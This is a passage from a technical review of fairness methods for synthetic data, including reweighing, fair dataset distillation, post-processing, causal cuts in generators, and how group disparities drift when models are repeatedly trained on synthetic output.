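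The method needs an accurate generator and a downstream model that predicts about as well as the classifier used for the correction. It also works best if the downstream model's inputs include the protected attribute. After the correction, a woman and a man with the same job and education can have different probabilities of a positive label, and a model can learn this difference only if its inputs include sex or information that predicts it. A lender that is not allowed to use sex as an input could lose much of the benefit, as in the reweighing example.

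Strong statistical parity also conflicts with equalised odds when the real rates differ. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 35% of each group in the 1,000-person example and identifies 80% of the high earners in both. It must then wrongly select 30% of the low-earning women but only 14% of the low-earning men.

*TabularARGN* (2025) describes an open-source generator that includes this method as an option. However, correcting one label helps only with models that predict that label. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) proposes FLIP, a generator that does not assume a particular prediction task. FLIP learns to represent the real data, then separates the protected attribute from everything else while providing a form of differential privacy. This addresses proxies in the training data, but real people's features are still related to their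 sex. In the degree example, both degree and income were independent of sex in the corrected data, but the model still had a gap of 12.9 points on real people. Nagesh and colleagues warn that a model trained on debiased data "may appear fair while operating in a biased world". They recommend combining fair synthetic data with corrections to the classifier and qualitative audits.

### Evidence from dataset distillation

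Dataset distillation provides a second line of evidence. It compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples, chosen so that a model trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on all the data. The examples don't need to look realistic. They usually have labels but no protected attribute, so researchers can't check their P(Y, A) directly, but they can change how much each group influences the examples.

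Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Supervised Dataset Distillation for Text Classification*, distilled two text datasets. One task was to classify the sentiment of social media posts written in African American or Standard American English. The other was to identify which of 28 occupations a biography described, with gender as the protected attribute. The distilled datasets contained only 20 and 280 examples, respectively. In some tests, the researchers first discarded real records until every group had the same number within each class, which makes label and group independent. The gaps here are differences in true positive rates, in percentage points:

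| Training data | Sentiment, gap | Sentiment, accuracy | Occupation, gap | Occupation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 38.8 | 72.3% | 14.9 | 82.3% |
| Real, balanced | 12.3 | 75.4% | 9.5 | 83.8% |
| Distilled | 37.6 | 71.3% | 13.3 | 79.7% |
| Distilled from balanced data | 11.2 | 75.7% | 9.3 | 73.2% |

Distillation preserved most of the disparity, and balancing reduced it. The gaps that remained after balancing were about the same with and without distillation, so distillation did not cause them. Balancing also lowered accuracy with the distilled occupation data. Han and colleagues suggest that ten examples per occupation were too few, and accuracy rose when they used more.

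Many methods for distilling images work by matching averages. For each label, they adjust the synthetic images until a neural network's average internal representation of them equals its average for the real images. A representation is the list of numbers that the network computes from an image. If m(a, y) is the average for group a with label y, the method aims for

Σ P(a | y) · m(a, y)

The weights P(a | y) come from the joint distribution of label and group, while the averages m(a, y) depend on P(X | A, Y). The two factors from the start of this section can therefore vary separately.

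*FairDD* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2024) matches the synthetic images to each group's average separately and gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. The paper measures fairness by the largest gap between groups in a model's accuracy on any one class. On a dataset of celebrity faces, this gap was 24.9 points for a model trained on all the real images and 40.3 points for one trained on 50 synthetic images per class from ordinary distillation. With the same number of synthetic images, FairDD reduced the gap to 14.1 points and raised accuracy from 64.6% to 68.5%, compared with 74.1% for training on all the real images.

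*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) shows why equal weights may not be enough. Suppose the averages of two groups with the same label are a distance d apart. In the 1,000-person example, women are 12% of the high earners, so the ordinary target would be 0.88d from the women's average and 0.12d from the men's. With equal weights, the target is 0.5d from each. It then favours neither group, but it doesn't match either average unless d is zero.

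They tested this on photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, with colour and greyscale versions as the two groups. In the experiment below, one group made up 80% of the images, and they gradually increased the separation between the groups' representations. The table shows the largest gap in correct classification, in percentage points, for one distillation method with 50 synthetic images per class. COBRA, their own method, matches the synthetic images to an equally weighted average of the groups.

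| Separation | All real images | Ordinary distillation | FairDD | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.3 | 46.1 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 62.2 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 59.0 | 74.9 | 19.7 | 19.5 |

The imbalance did harm only when the groups differed. In a second experiment that held the separation between the groups fixed, increasing the larger group's share from 60% to 85% raised the gap from 27.1 to 78.5 points with ordinary distillation, but only from 8.5 to 13.3 with COBRA.

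COBRA's advantage over FairDD is harder to explain. The distillation method in the table minimises squared distances, for which both papers' formulas give the same ideal target, the plain average of the group averages. The advantage may therefore come from how the optimisation runs in practice. It had almost disappeared at the greatest separation, where both methods left a gap of nearly 20 points even though they gave the two groups equal weight.

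## How correcting the joint distribution compares with other interventions

Reweighing corrects P(Y, A) by changing only how much each combination of label and group counts, leaving the records within each combination unchanged. Other interventions change the generator, the model's training or its predictions. They can affect things that reweighing does not, such as the model's error rates or its use of proxies, but each requires control over a different part of the process.

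### Adjusting predictions instead of data

Post-processing changes a trained model's decisions depending on the group. The best-known version, proposed by Hardt and colleagues, equalises both error rates across groups. It could be applied to the lender that trained on reweighed data and approved every manager and no clerk, since that lender's error rates differed by about 20 points between women and men.

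Suppose the lender now also approves a random 18.1% of the female clerks and rejects a random 15.5% of the male managers. Men and women then have the same true positive rate (67%) and false positive rate (31%), and the gap in their approval rates falls from 30 percentage points to 7.8. Wrong decisions rise from 274 to 313 per 1,000 people. The way to equalise the error rates with the fewest total errors would be to reject everyone, which is wrong only for the 250 high earners.

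Reject-option classification, another post-processing method, changes only decisions close to the model's threshold, and it changes them in favour of the disadvantaged group.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six real datasets, using a range of methods that change the data or the training. They then took the most accurate model for each task and gave each group its own threshold. At every level of disparity in error rates, the adjusted model was about as accurate as the best competitor or better. They did not test reweighing. Theory also supports the result, since adjusting a model's thresholds is close to optimal if its scores are close to the best possible, but models trained on noisy synthetic data may not meet that condition.

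### Fairness methods on private synthetic data

Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether fairness methods still work on private synthetic data. They compared real data and private synthetic data, each with and without a fairness method. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome records from Utah and a simulated dataset with planted bias. They generated the synthetic data with AIM for the main results and with MST for a further check, at twelve privacy budgets from ε = 0.05 to 20. Of the eight fairness methods, three change the data, two constrain training and three adjust predictions. They applied these methods to three types of classifier.

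About 21,000 AIM runs that used a fairness method were each compared with an otherwise identical run that used none. On average, the methods reduced the parity gap in predictions by 8.8 percentage points and the gap in true positive rates by 11.9 points, but widened the accuracy gap between groups by 2.0 points.

These averages pool very different methods, which the study also compares individually. Reweighing consistently reduced the parity gap but measurably lowered accuracy and F1 score, and it reduced the gap in true positive rates less. It was still the best of the three methods that change the data, since one of the others had almost no effect and the other nearly eliminated the gaps but made the models much less useful. Reject-option classification and equalised-odds post-processing reduced both gaps more than reweighing did, while accuracy stayed fairly close to that of the uncorrected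 models. The losses were larger in some settings, such as the simulated data, where reject-option classification often brought the gaps close to zero but lowered accuracy or F1 by anywhere from a few points to the low double digits. Equalised-odds post-processing typically lowered them more.

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi calculated each model's distance from a perfect one. With U for accuracy or F1 score and m for the gap in positive predictions or true positive rates, the distance is

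√(½(1 − U)² + ½m²)

The better of the two successful post-processing methods came closer to perfection than the best data method in 72.8% of comparisons, and closer than the best training method in 79.2%. Its average advantage over the data methods was 0.020, about what a model with 80% accuracy would gain if its gap fell from 15 to 10 percentage points.

Post-processing had an advantage over the other methods because the researchers calibrated it on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover, so they repeated the test with synthetic calibration records. The noise mattered more at privacy budgets below 1, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

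Reweighing is less predictable with other generators. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the output of five generators, including CTGAN, PATE-GAN and DECAF, on three education datasets. The paper's fairness score combines differences between groups in error rates, true positive rates and ROC curves, but not the parity gap. On the two larger datasets, reweighing raised the score with every generator, by 0.6% to 21.5%. On the smallest, which has 395 students, it lowered the score with four of the five generators.

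Deleting the protected attribute worked almost as well as reweighing, which never beat it by more than 3.8 percentage points on the two larger datasets. Liu and colleagues generated each synthetic dataset only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

They also concluded that DECAF offered the best balance between privacy and fairness. But on the first two of the three datasets, classifiers trained on its data did about as well as guessing. Their AUCs across the three were 47%, 51% and 71%, compared with 97%, 62% and 84% for classifiers trained on real data.

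### Cutting paths inside the generator

DECAF, by van Breugel and colleagues, is a GAN that follows a causal graph, a diagram of which columns influence which others. A separate network generates each column from the columns that influence it. To cut a link to a column, DECAF gives that column's network a substitute value, such as a sex drawn at random, instead of the value in the record.

The user can choose between three sets of cuts:

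- **The direct link** from the protected attribute to the label.
- **Unaccepted paths**, which are all the routes by which the label depends on the protected attribute, except those through factors that the user accepts as legitimate.
- **Every path**, which separates the label from all columns related to the protected attribute.

In the 1,000-person example, suppose that sex influences occupation, and both influence income. If DECAF cuts the direct link between sex and income, the income network receives a random sex, which is female 30% of the time. About 44% of managers and 10.5% of clerks then have high incomes, whether they are women or men. The parity gap in the labels falls from 21.4 points to about 10, and the remaining gap exists because a larger share of men are managers. If DECAF also cuts the link between occupation and income, everyone has the same 24% chance of a high income.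 This reduces the gap to zero, but leaves nothing in the data that a model could use to predict income.

Cutting the link between sex and occupation would also equalise the synthetic labels and leave occupation useful for prediction. However, a model trained on that table would learn that managers earn more, and because more men are managers in the real population, its predictions there would still favour men. DECAF therefore cuts links to the label instead. Unlike reweighing, this deals with proxies such as occupation, but it removes information useful for predicting the label.

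Van Breugel and colleagues tested the cuts on Adult, training a neural network on the synthetic records:

| Cut | Parity gap in predictions (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 78.1% |
| Direct link | 5.4 | 76.5% |
| Unaccepted paths | 3.9 | 76.9% |
| Every path | 0.1 | 67.2% |

These results look very good, particularly for the direct link, where almost nothing was lost. *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* reproduced most of the data quality results on Adult. The fairness results followed the same general pattern, but the numbers were not comparable. The study could not reproduce a second experiment, in which van Breugel and colleagues had planted a bias in credit data, although the replication involved rewriting large parts of the code and changing the set-up considerably.

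DECAF cannot enforce equal opportunity or equalised odds, because those depend on a particular model's errors, but post-processing can, because it starts with a trained model.

*PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) applies the same idea to MST. Before MST selects the pairs of columns to measure, PreFair removes every pair that would connect the label to a column outside an approved list. On Adult, the list includes education, occupation and working hours, so sex can be related to income only through columns on the list. Finding the best tree under this restriction is computationally intractable in general, so the practical version of PreFair adds one pair at a time.

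At ε = 1, a neural network trained on PreFair's Adult data had 64% of the parity gap and 99.8% of the accuracy of one trained on ordinary MST data. On COMPAS, it had only 86.2% of the accuracy. That loss would take a classifier from 62% accuracy to 53%, the same as guessing one outcome every time on COMPAS. It is unclear how much the parity gap fell on COMPAS. According to the paper's summary, it was 66% of MST's, but the detailed results for the same type of model and the same budget show a fall from 25 points to 7.5.

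### What each cut removes and costs

Golob and colleagues tested all three sets of cuts on ten generators from four families, in 2,640 runs on Adult and COMPAS. One family uses TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts one column of a table from others, to generate records a column at a time. The researchers compared every run with an otherwise identical run without cuts. These are the parity gaps in predictions on Adult, in percentage points, with the classifier's AUC in brackets:

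| | No cut | Direct link | Unaccepted paths | Every path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 21.0 (79.4%) | 19.2 (79.5%) | 12.5 (73.7%) | 10.3 (64.0%) |
| GANs | 16.4 (77.0%) | 14.4 (76.2%) | 3.6 (61.2%) | 1.8 (53.5%) |
| Diffusion | 15.9 (80.5%) | 15.9 (80.5%) | 3.9 (62.2%) | 2.5 (49.3%) |
| TabPFN | 20.0 (84.6%) | 20.0 (84.2%) | 8.1 (65.5%) | 5.6 (48.9%) |

Cutting the direct link had little or no effect on Adult, unlike in the original DECAF results. The other columns evidently carry enough information about sex to preserve the gap. But on COMPAS, the same cut reduced TabPFN's gap from 33.8 points to 22.6 and lowered AUC by only 1.7 points.

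Cutting every path reduced the gap much more, but with three of the four families it left the classifier little or no better than chance on Adult. The marginals-based synthesizers reduced the gap less but preserved more of the AUC. Golob and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the fact that a marginals-based synthesizer excludes forbidden pairs before fitting, whereas the other generators have to produce records from combinations of values absent from their training data. Per link removed, cutting unaccepted paths lowered AUC about 2.5 times as much for the GANs and diffusion models as for the marginals-based synthesizers.

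To find out how much of the reduction in the gap came from less accurate models, Golob and colleagues took synthetic data without cuts and scrambled its labels until a classifier's AUC fell by as much as it had with the cuts. In this larger test on eleven datasets, scrambling TabPFN's labels removed 98% as much of the gap as cutting every path did, and 82% as much as cutting the unaccepted paths. The figures for diffusion were 96% and 75%. Most of the benefit of the cuts could therefore have come from making the labels harder to predict, which doesn't require a causal graph.

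Cutting every path changed the average distance between real and synthetic pairs of columns by only 0.003, so a publisher who checked only that distance would miss the damage.

### Four kinds of intervention on the same data

Golob and colleagues also added their cuts to Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark, so that every intervention started from data by the same synthesizer, MST. They trained XGBoost classifiers with five random seeds and measured the parity gap in predictions on real people. These are the main results in percentage points:

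| Intervention | Adult, ε = 1 | Adult, ε = 10 | COMPAS, ε = 1 | COMPAS, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Reweighing | 8.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient (in training) | 4.7 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Reject option | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Generator, direct link cut | 7.3 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 15.5 |
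| Generator, unaccepted paths cut | 1.5 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| Generator, every path cut | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 14.8 |

Equalised-odds post-processing had the smallest gaps on COMPAS, and on Adult its gaps were about the same as those from cutting every path. Reject-option classification left almost the same gap in all four cases, perhaps because it stops at a preset tolerance. But a third post-processing method, which is also meant to keep the model's probabilities accurate, widened the COMPAS gap to more than 40 points at both budgets.

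All these gaps should be read with caution, because every method's accuracy was within about a point of what a model would get by always guessing the more common label (76% on Adult and 53% on COMPAS). Such a model has no parity gap. Even without correction, the gap on Adult was only about 7 points, far below the 19.6 points in the real labels. Accuracy can understate what a model has learned, and in the main experiment classifiers trained on MST's Adult data had an AUC of 74.2%. But this table does not report AUC, so a small gap here could mean either that the model is fair or that it learned little.

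Golob and colleagues found that reweighing widened the gap in three cases and halved it in the fourth, which is hard to reconcile with Angelozzi and Arcolezi's finding that it is reliable. The synthesizer explains part of the difference. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's main results use AIM. When they used MST, models were much less useful than those trained on real data, even with fairness methods and however large the privacy budget. But they also found that reweighing noticeably reduced the parity gap with MST and XGBoost, the combination Golob and colleagues used, so neither the synthesizer nor the classifier can fully explain the difference.

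Chance probably contributed to these results. Golob and colleagues used five seeds and two privacy budgets, compared with 20 seeds and 12 budgets in the original study, and they give no margins of error for this table. The row for the direct link may show how large the noise is. In 15 runs on Adult, the private marginals-based generators never selected the direct link between protected attribute and label, so there was nothing to cut. If that was also true here, the changes of 0.5 and 1.1 points in that row are due to chance. Reweighing's increases of 1.2 and 1.9 points on Adult are not much larger.

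Reweighing can also widen the parity gap when a model rarely predicts the positive label. Suppose MST has left out the link between sex and income in the 1,000-person example, so that 47.1% of managers of either sex have high incomes. A model that predicts a high income when the probability exceeds 50% then predicts one for nobody, so its parity gap is zero. Reweighing this table raises the rate to 59% for female managers and lowers it to 43% for male managers. A model that uses sex now predicts high incomes for 20% of women and no men. The gap between women's and men's average predicted probabilities shrinks from 11.2 points to 2.0, but the gap in the predictions grows from zero to 20 points in women's favour. Golob and colleagues report absolute gaps, which do not show whether something like this happened in their runs.

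### Who can apply each correction

Post-processing did best in both benchmarks, but only someone who controls the deployed model can use it. That person needs the model's predictions or scores, each individual's group at the time of the decision, and records with known outcomes for calibration. A statistics office that publishes a synthetic table does not control the models that others train on it. Even a lender that runs its own model may be unable to use post-processing. For example, US lenders cannot collect applicants' race for car loans.

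A publisher can release a table that already includes the correction by intervening in the generator, but also by resampling the synthetic records with reweighing's weights or changing some labels before release. Golob and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that, of the four places to intervene, only the generator allows this.

The two kinds of corrected table suit different users. A resampled table keeps most of the features' information about the label, so a model trained on it can be useful but can still treat real groups unequally through proxies. A table from a generator that has cut every path protects against careless users much better, but on Adult it left almost no information for predicting the label. A bank that trains its own model would usually do better with a faithful table. It could adjust its decisions by group where the law allows, check the error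 rates on real customers, and revise the adjustment when its customer base changes.

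## What happens when models are trained on synthetic data repeatedly

When people train new models on published synthetic records, each model inherits the previous one's errors and adds its own. An error in P(Y, A) that is too small to notice in one round can grow over repeated rounds. Random sampling causes some of this error even when every generator fits its training data exactly.

### Drift from sampling

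Suppose a generator learns the exact distribution of its training data and draws n records from it. The next generator learns from those records, and so on. Population geneticists use the same model for gene variants that spread or disappear by chance. The lecture notes *Population genetics* (2024) derive its main properties.

If a cell has share s in one round, its share s′ in the next has mean s and variance s(1 − s)/n. The share therefore wanders without any tendency to rise or fall. But the expected value of s(1 − s), which is zero once a cell has either disappeared or taken over the whole table, shrinks every round:

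E[s′(1 − s′)] = s − [s² + s(1 − s)/n] = s(1 − s)(1 − 1/n)

If a cell has share s of the distribution and each round generates n records, the probability that the cell receives none in a given round is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a cell with an expected count of 3, this is about 5%. A cell that reaches zero never returns, because the next generator has no examples of it.

In the 1,000-person example, the number of high-earning women typically differs from 30 by 5 or 6 after one round and by 17 after ten. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give an approximate formula for the probability that a rare cell has disappeared by round t:

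e^(−2ns/t)

Here, s is the cell's original share. The high-earning women have about a 30% chance of disappearing by round 50 and a 55% chance by round 100. A group of 8 people, like the Asian women in the COMPAS records, has at least a 20% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

Benati and colleagues tested the formula on a small neural network that predicted sequences of 30 possible states. They retrained it on its own output, with 100,000 samples per round, until there was a state it could no longer produce. This took 311 rounds on average over 100 repetitions, and the spread of the times closely matched what the formula predicted. Sampling noise was evidently the main cause of the loss in this network, though the researchers do not claim that it is the only cause in general.

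Sampling leaves a parity gap unchanged on average, because each group's expected rate stays the same as long as the group remains in the data. In any one chain of generators, however, the gap moves away from its true value. For the 1,000 people, the typical error is 2.5 points after one round and nearly 8 after ten. A dataset that starts with no disparity will therefore acquire one, in a random direction.

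### Errors that point the same way

Real generators also make systematic errors, which accumulate from round to round instead of partly canceling as random errors do. Suppose each generator turns 5% of the high-earning women in its training data into low-earning women. The first generator loses 1.5 of the 30, which is much less than the typical sampling error, so comparing the two tables would probably not reveal the problem. After ten rounds, only 18 remain on average, and the gap has grown from 21.4 points to 25.4. After 30 rounds, about 6 remain.

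Some systematic errors distort the data only in the first round of training. The earlier generator that left out the direct link between sex and income shrank the gap from 21.4 points to 11.2. If a second generator with the same links were trained on that output, the gap would stay at 11.2 apart from noise, because income in the synthetic table already depends on sex only through occupation.

A disparity can also grow when it changes how much data users supply. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that serves one group of users poorly. Members of that group send it fewer queries, so the next model has less data about them.

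### How real data limits the drift

Adding new real records in each round keeps the data closer to the original distribution and can restore a cell that has disappeared. If a tenth of the 1,000 records in every round came from the real population, sampling would typically make the number of high-earning women differ from its original value by about 12, however many rounds passed.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a similar limit for systematic errors. In their model, the dataset gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model in each round, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. The limit requires the bias in a model's output to match the bias in its training data to within δ on average, whatever labels that data contains. They first called this condition consistent calibration, and Taori and Hashimoto (2023) renamed it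 uniform faithfulness in the published version. If δ also doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the bias in the models' output never differs from the bias in the human data by more than

δ(m + k)/m

To see why, suppose the training data has drifted by d. The model's labels then drift by at most d + δ, but they make up only k/(m + k) of the new examples. In the worst case, the drift in the data settles where d = (d + δ)k/(m + k), which gives d = δk/m. The model adds another δ, for a total of δ(m + k)/m.

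The bias can therefore grow to twice the single-round error if people label half of the new examples, and to five times that error if they label a fifth. Without human labels, there is no limit. The theorem assumes that the features always come from the real population, so it covers drift in labels but not in whole synthetic records. The same arithmetic still applies to a single cell. If half of the records in each round were real, the generator that loses 5% of high-earning women would end up about 3 short of the original 30 instead of losing nearly all of them.

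Whether a model meets the condition depends partly on how it chooses labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs in which female doctors and nurses look alike and two thirds of the women are nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label labels all the women as nurses, while one that draws labels at random in the proportions it has learned keeps the share of nurses at two thirds.

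Random draws can preserve the overall rate without preserving the gap between groups, because a generator can meet the condition for one but not the other. If a model labels the 1,000 people by occupation alone, for example, random draws keep the overall rate at 25% but shrink the gap to 11.2 points, just as the missing link did.

In the experiments, bias grew more when the single-round error was larger. In a collection of images that was half dogs, the share of dogs in the predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, even when models labelled 80% of the new images. In photographs of activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, an error of 20 points. When people supply half of the new labels, the bound allows an error of 40 points, which is no constraint because it would take the share above 100%. After 16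 rounds, the share was 95%, or 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels. For activities with mostly male labels, the male share of predictions rose.

A third experiment, with the language model GPT-2, compared random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive output, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Deliberately overfitting the model, so that it reproduced the proportions in its training data more closely, lowered the final beam search average to 0.8. Overfitting may not reduce other biases, since Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports that it did not stop GPT-2 from becoming more politically skewed with each round of training on its own output.

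Taori and Hashimoto measured drift and changed how models produced their output, but they did not control the joint distribution of label and group. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a theoretical study of generators trained on mixtures of real and synthetic data, concludes that more representative real data can still improve later models even if earlier ones learned from distorted data.

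### Drawing every round to a fixed table

Requesting every round's records in the proportions of a fixed table can also stop the drift in P(Y, A). Each round takes its proportions from the table instead of the previous output, so neither sampling noise nor systematic error can accumulate in the joint distribution as long as the generator returns records from the requested cells.

The features within each cell still come from the previous output, so they continue to drift. The sample size that determines this drift is the number of records in the cell. Of the 30 high-earning women, 18 (60%) are managers. This share, s, will typically be off by 9 percentage points after one round and by 26 after ten. The expected value of s(1 − s) halves in about 20 rounds, compared with about 690 for a share of all 1,000 records. An occupation held by only one of the 30 women has a 36% chance of disappearing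 in the first round.

None of this changes P(Y, A), but it changes what a model learns. If all the high-earning women end up as managers, a model trained on the table will learn that female clerks never have high incomes, even though 10% of women are still high earners.

Generating more records per cell slows the drift. With 250 in each cell, s(1 − s) takes about 170 rounds to halve. But a larger sample does not reduce systematic errors, such as a generator's bias toward the most common careers. Nagesh and colleagues warn that their generator's reported group balance applies to a single round of sampling, and that repeated training on its output without new real data may cause drift.

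### Quotas in chains of classifiers and generators

Wyllie and colleagues tested quotas for combinations of label and group over many rounds, using four image datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Groups | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST (handwritten digits) | 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green | 40 |
| ColoredSVHN (house numbers) | 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green | 40 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | "Attractive" or not | Men, women | 5–10 |
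| FairFace (faces) | Male or not | Seven races, two age bands | 5–10 |

They first trained a generator and separate annotators for label and group on the real images. In one set of experiments, all later images came from this first generator, and each new classifier trained on labels from the previous one. In another, each new generator also trained on images from the previous one.

The chains of classifiers became less accurate and less fair. On the two digit datasets, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 rounds. On ColoredSVHN, the parity gap in predictions and the violation of equalised odds each grew by about 20 points. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten rounds. On CelebA, accuracy was near chance from the start because the first generator produced far too many faces with the unfavourable label.

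The chains of generators did more damage. On CelebA, the downstream classifiers' accuracy fell by 15%, and the share of men, the minority group, fell from 42% of the real images to zero in the generated ones. Even with only 1,000 images per round, sampling alone would typically move that share by less than 5 points over nine rounds, so the generators must have made systematic errors. This evidence is limited, though, because the classifiers' accuracy was only around 60% to begin with, and the group shares came from an annotator trained on real faces, which may misjudge badly degraded images.

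The direction of the drift was hard to predict. On ColoredMNIST, one label came to dominate, but the two groups stayed about equal. On ColoredSVHN, a single combination of label and group reached 60% of the data. On FairFace, the labels and groups stayed balanced, but the images deteriorated badly. Stable proportions are therefore not evidence that the features within each combination of label and group have been preserved.

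The decline was visible only on real test data. When a classifier was tested against its predecessor's labels, its accuracy was nearly 100% and its violation of equalised odds was zero.

Wyllie and colleagues propose STAR, a procedure that fills each training batch by quotas. To make a batch of size b, STAR draws a pool of b + r images, annotates them with label and group, and takes up to b/4 images from each of the four combinations of label and group. If a combination has too few images, STAR fills the remaining places at random from the rest of the pool. Reparation therefore requires drawing r extra images per batch, and r was 25% of the batch size for most datasets.

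This limit on the pool keeps the correction modest. Attractive men are 11.7% of the real CelebA images, so a pool of 125 would contain about 15, but the quota for a batch of 100 is 25. STAR would take all 15 and fill most of the other places with attractive women, the largest cell. When generators train on these batches, later pools can become more balanced, so the correction can build up over rounds.

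STAR clearly reduced the parity gap and the violation of equalised odds in the chains of classifiers on every dataset except FairFace, where the first generator produced too few usable faces of most races. On ColoredMNIST, the violation of equalised odds began to rise again after round 15 while the parity gap kept falling, because the two criteria conflict when the original labels are related to group.

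In the chains of generators, applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of labels and groups better than applying it to the classifiers did. It improved fairness on ColoredMNIST and CelebA with some loss of accuracy, but it still did not balance the groups on CelebA. On ColoredSVHN, the training batches became more balanced, but the classifiers' parity gap and equalised-odds violation got worse. Wyllie and colleagues point out that choosing a small group's images more often exposes them to more rounds of mislabelling and degradation.

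Using real data for half of each training set greatly slowed the decline, but left less for STAR to improve. In one version, the real data also changed in response to the models. If a classifier often gave a group the unfavourable label, the next sample of real images contained more of that group with that label. In this version, STAR worked substantially better on ColoredMNIST when applied to the classifiers, because their more balanced predictions also kept the real sample balanced.

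STAR has a reparative target, which gives each combination of label and protected attribute an equal share instead of its share in the real data. On CelebA, that would more than double the share of men labelled attractive. The experiments test whether quotas can push a chain of models towards equality, but do not show how well quotas based on the real shares would preserve a real disparity. With either target, if the labels come from the previous classifier, a batch can meet its quotas even when many of its labels are wrong.

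### Drift in language models and image classifiers

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured drift in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it had written. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so people had written about half of the text. In the few-shot version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples.

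The fairness gap combines the differences between men's and women's true positive rates across professions when the model identifies a person's occupation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. These are the results when each round continued from the previous model:

| Round | Seeded, gap | Seeded, MMLU | Few-shot, gap | Few-shot, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
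| 0 (real text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The gap grew in the first round, when MMLU scores had hardly changed, which supports the claim that fairness worsens before the usual signs of model collapse appear. In the few-shot version, the gap later returned almost to its original size. By then, however, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU and its accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap probably reflects a worse model.

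Proskurina and colleagues also cite perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded version. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the synthetic biographies became more predictable. A variant in which each round restarted from the original model provides better evidence. The gap still reached 18.3 with seeds and 19.7 with few-shot prompts, while MMLU never fell below 37%. Small differences mean little, however, because the gap could change by about four points between consecutive rounds.

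The study fixed the number of biographies for each profession but not the numbers of men and women within each, so it measured the relation between profession and gender without controlling it. In the seeded version, the real openings probably carried over many people's genders, which would have kept P(Y, A) fairly close to the original. If so, the growing gap came mainly from the rest of the text.

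*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) kept the real images in the training set throughout and added generated images from up to three recent rounds. The experiments ran for ten rounds on coloured digits and on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, and for four rounds on Hard ImageNet, where objects tend to appear against typical backgrounds. The groups were colours or subclasses of objects, not people.

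Bias did not grow consistently. On the digits, introducing a relation between colour and label at the start had little effect on how bias developed. On CIFAR, classifiers trained from scratch had smaller differences in true positive rates after several rounds, although one lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Classifiers that started from pretrained weights more often became both less accurate and less fair. On Hard ImageNet, all the classifiers came to rely less on the background.

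Zhang and colleagues suggest that each round of training multiplies a model's bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the type of classifier and the quality of the generated images. Bias grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. They did not estimate the factor. Like Proskurina and colleagues, they measured drift without controlling the joint distribution of label and group.
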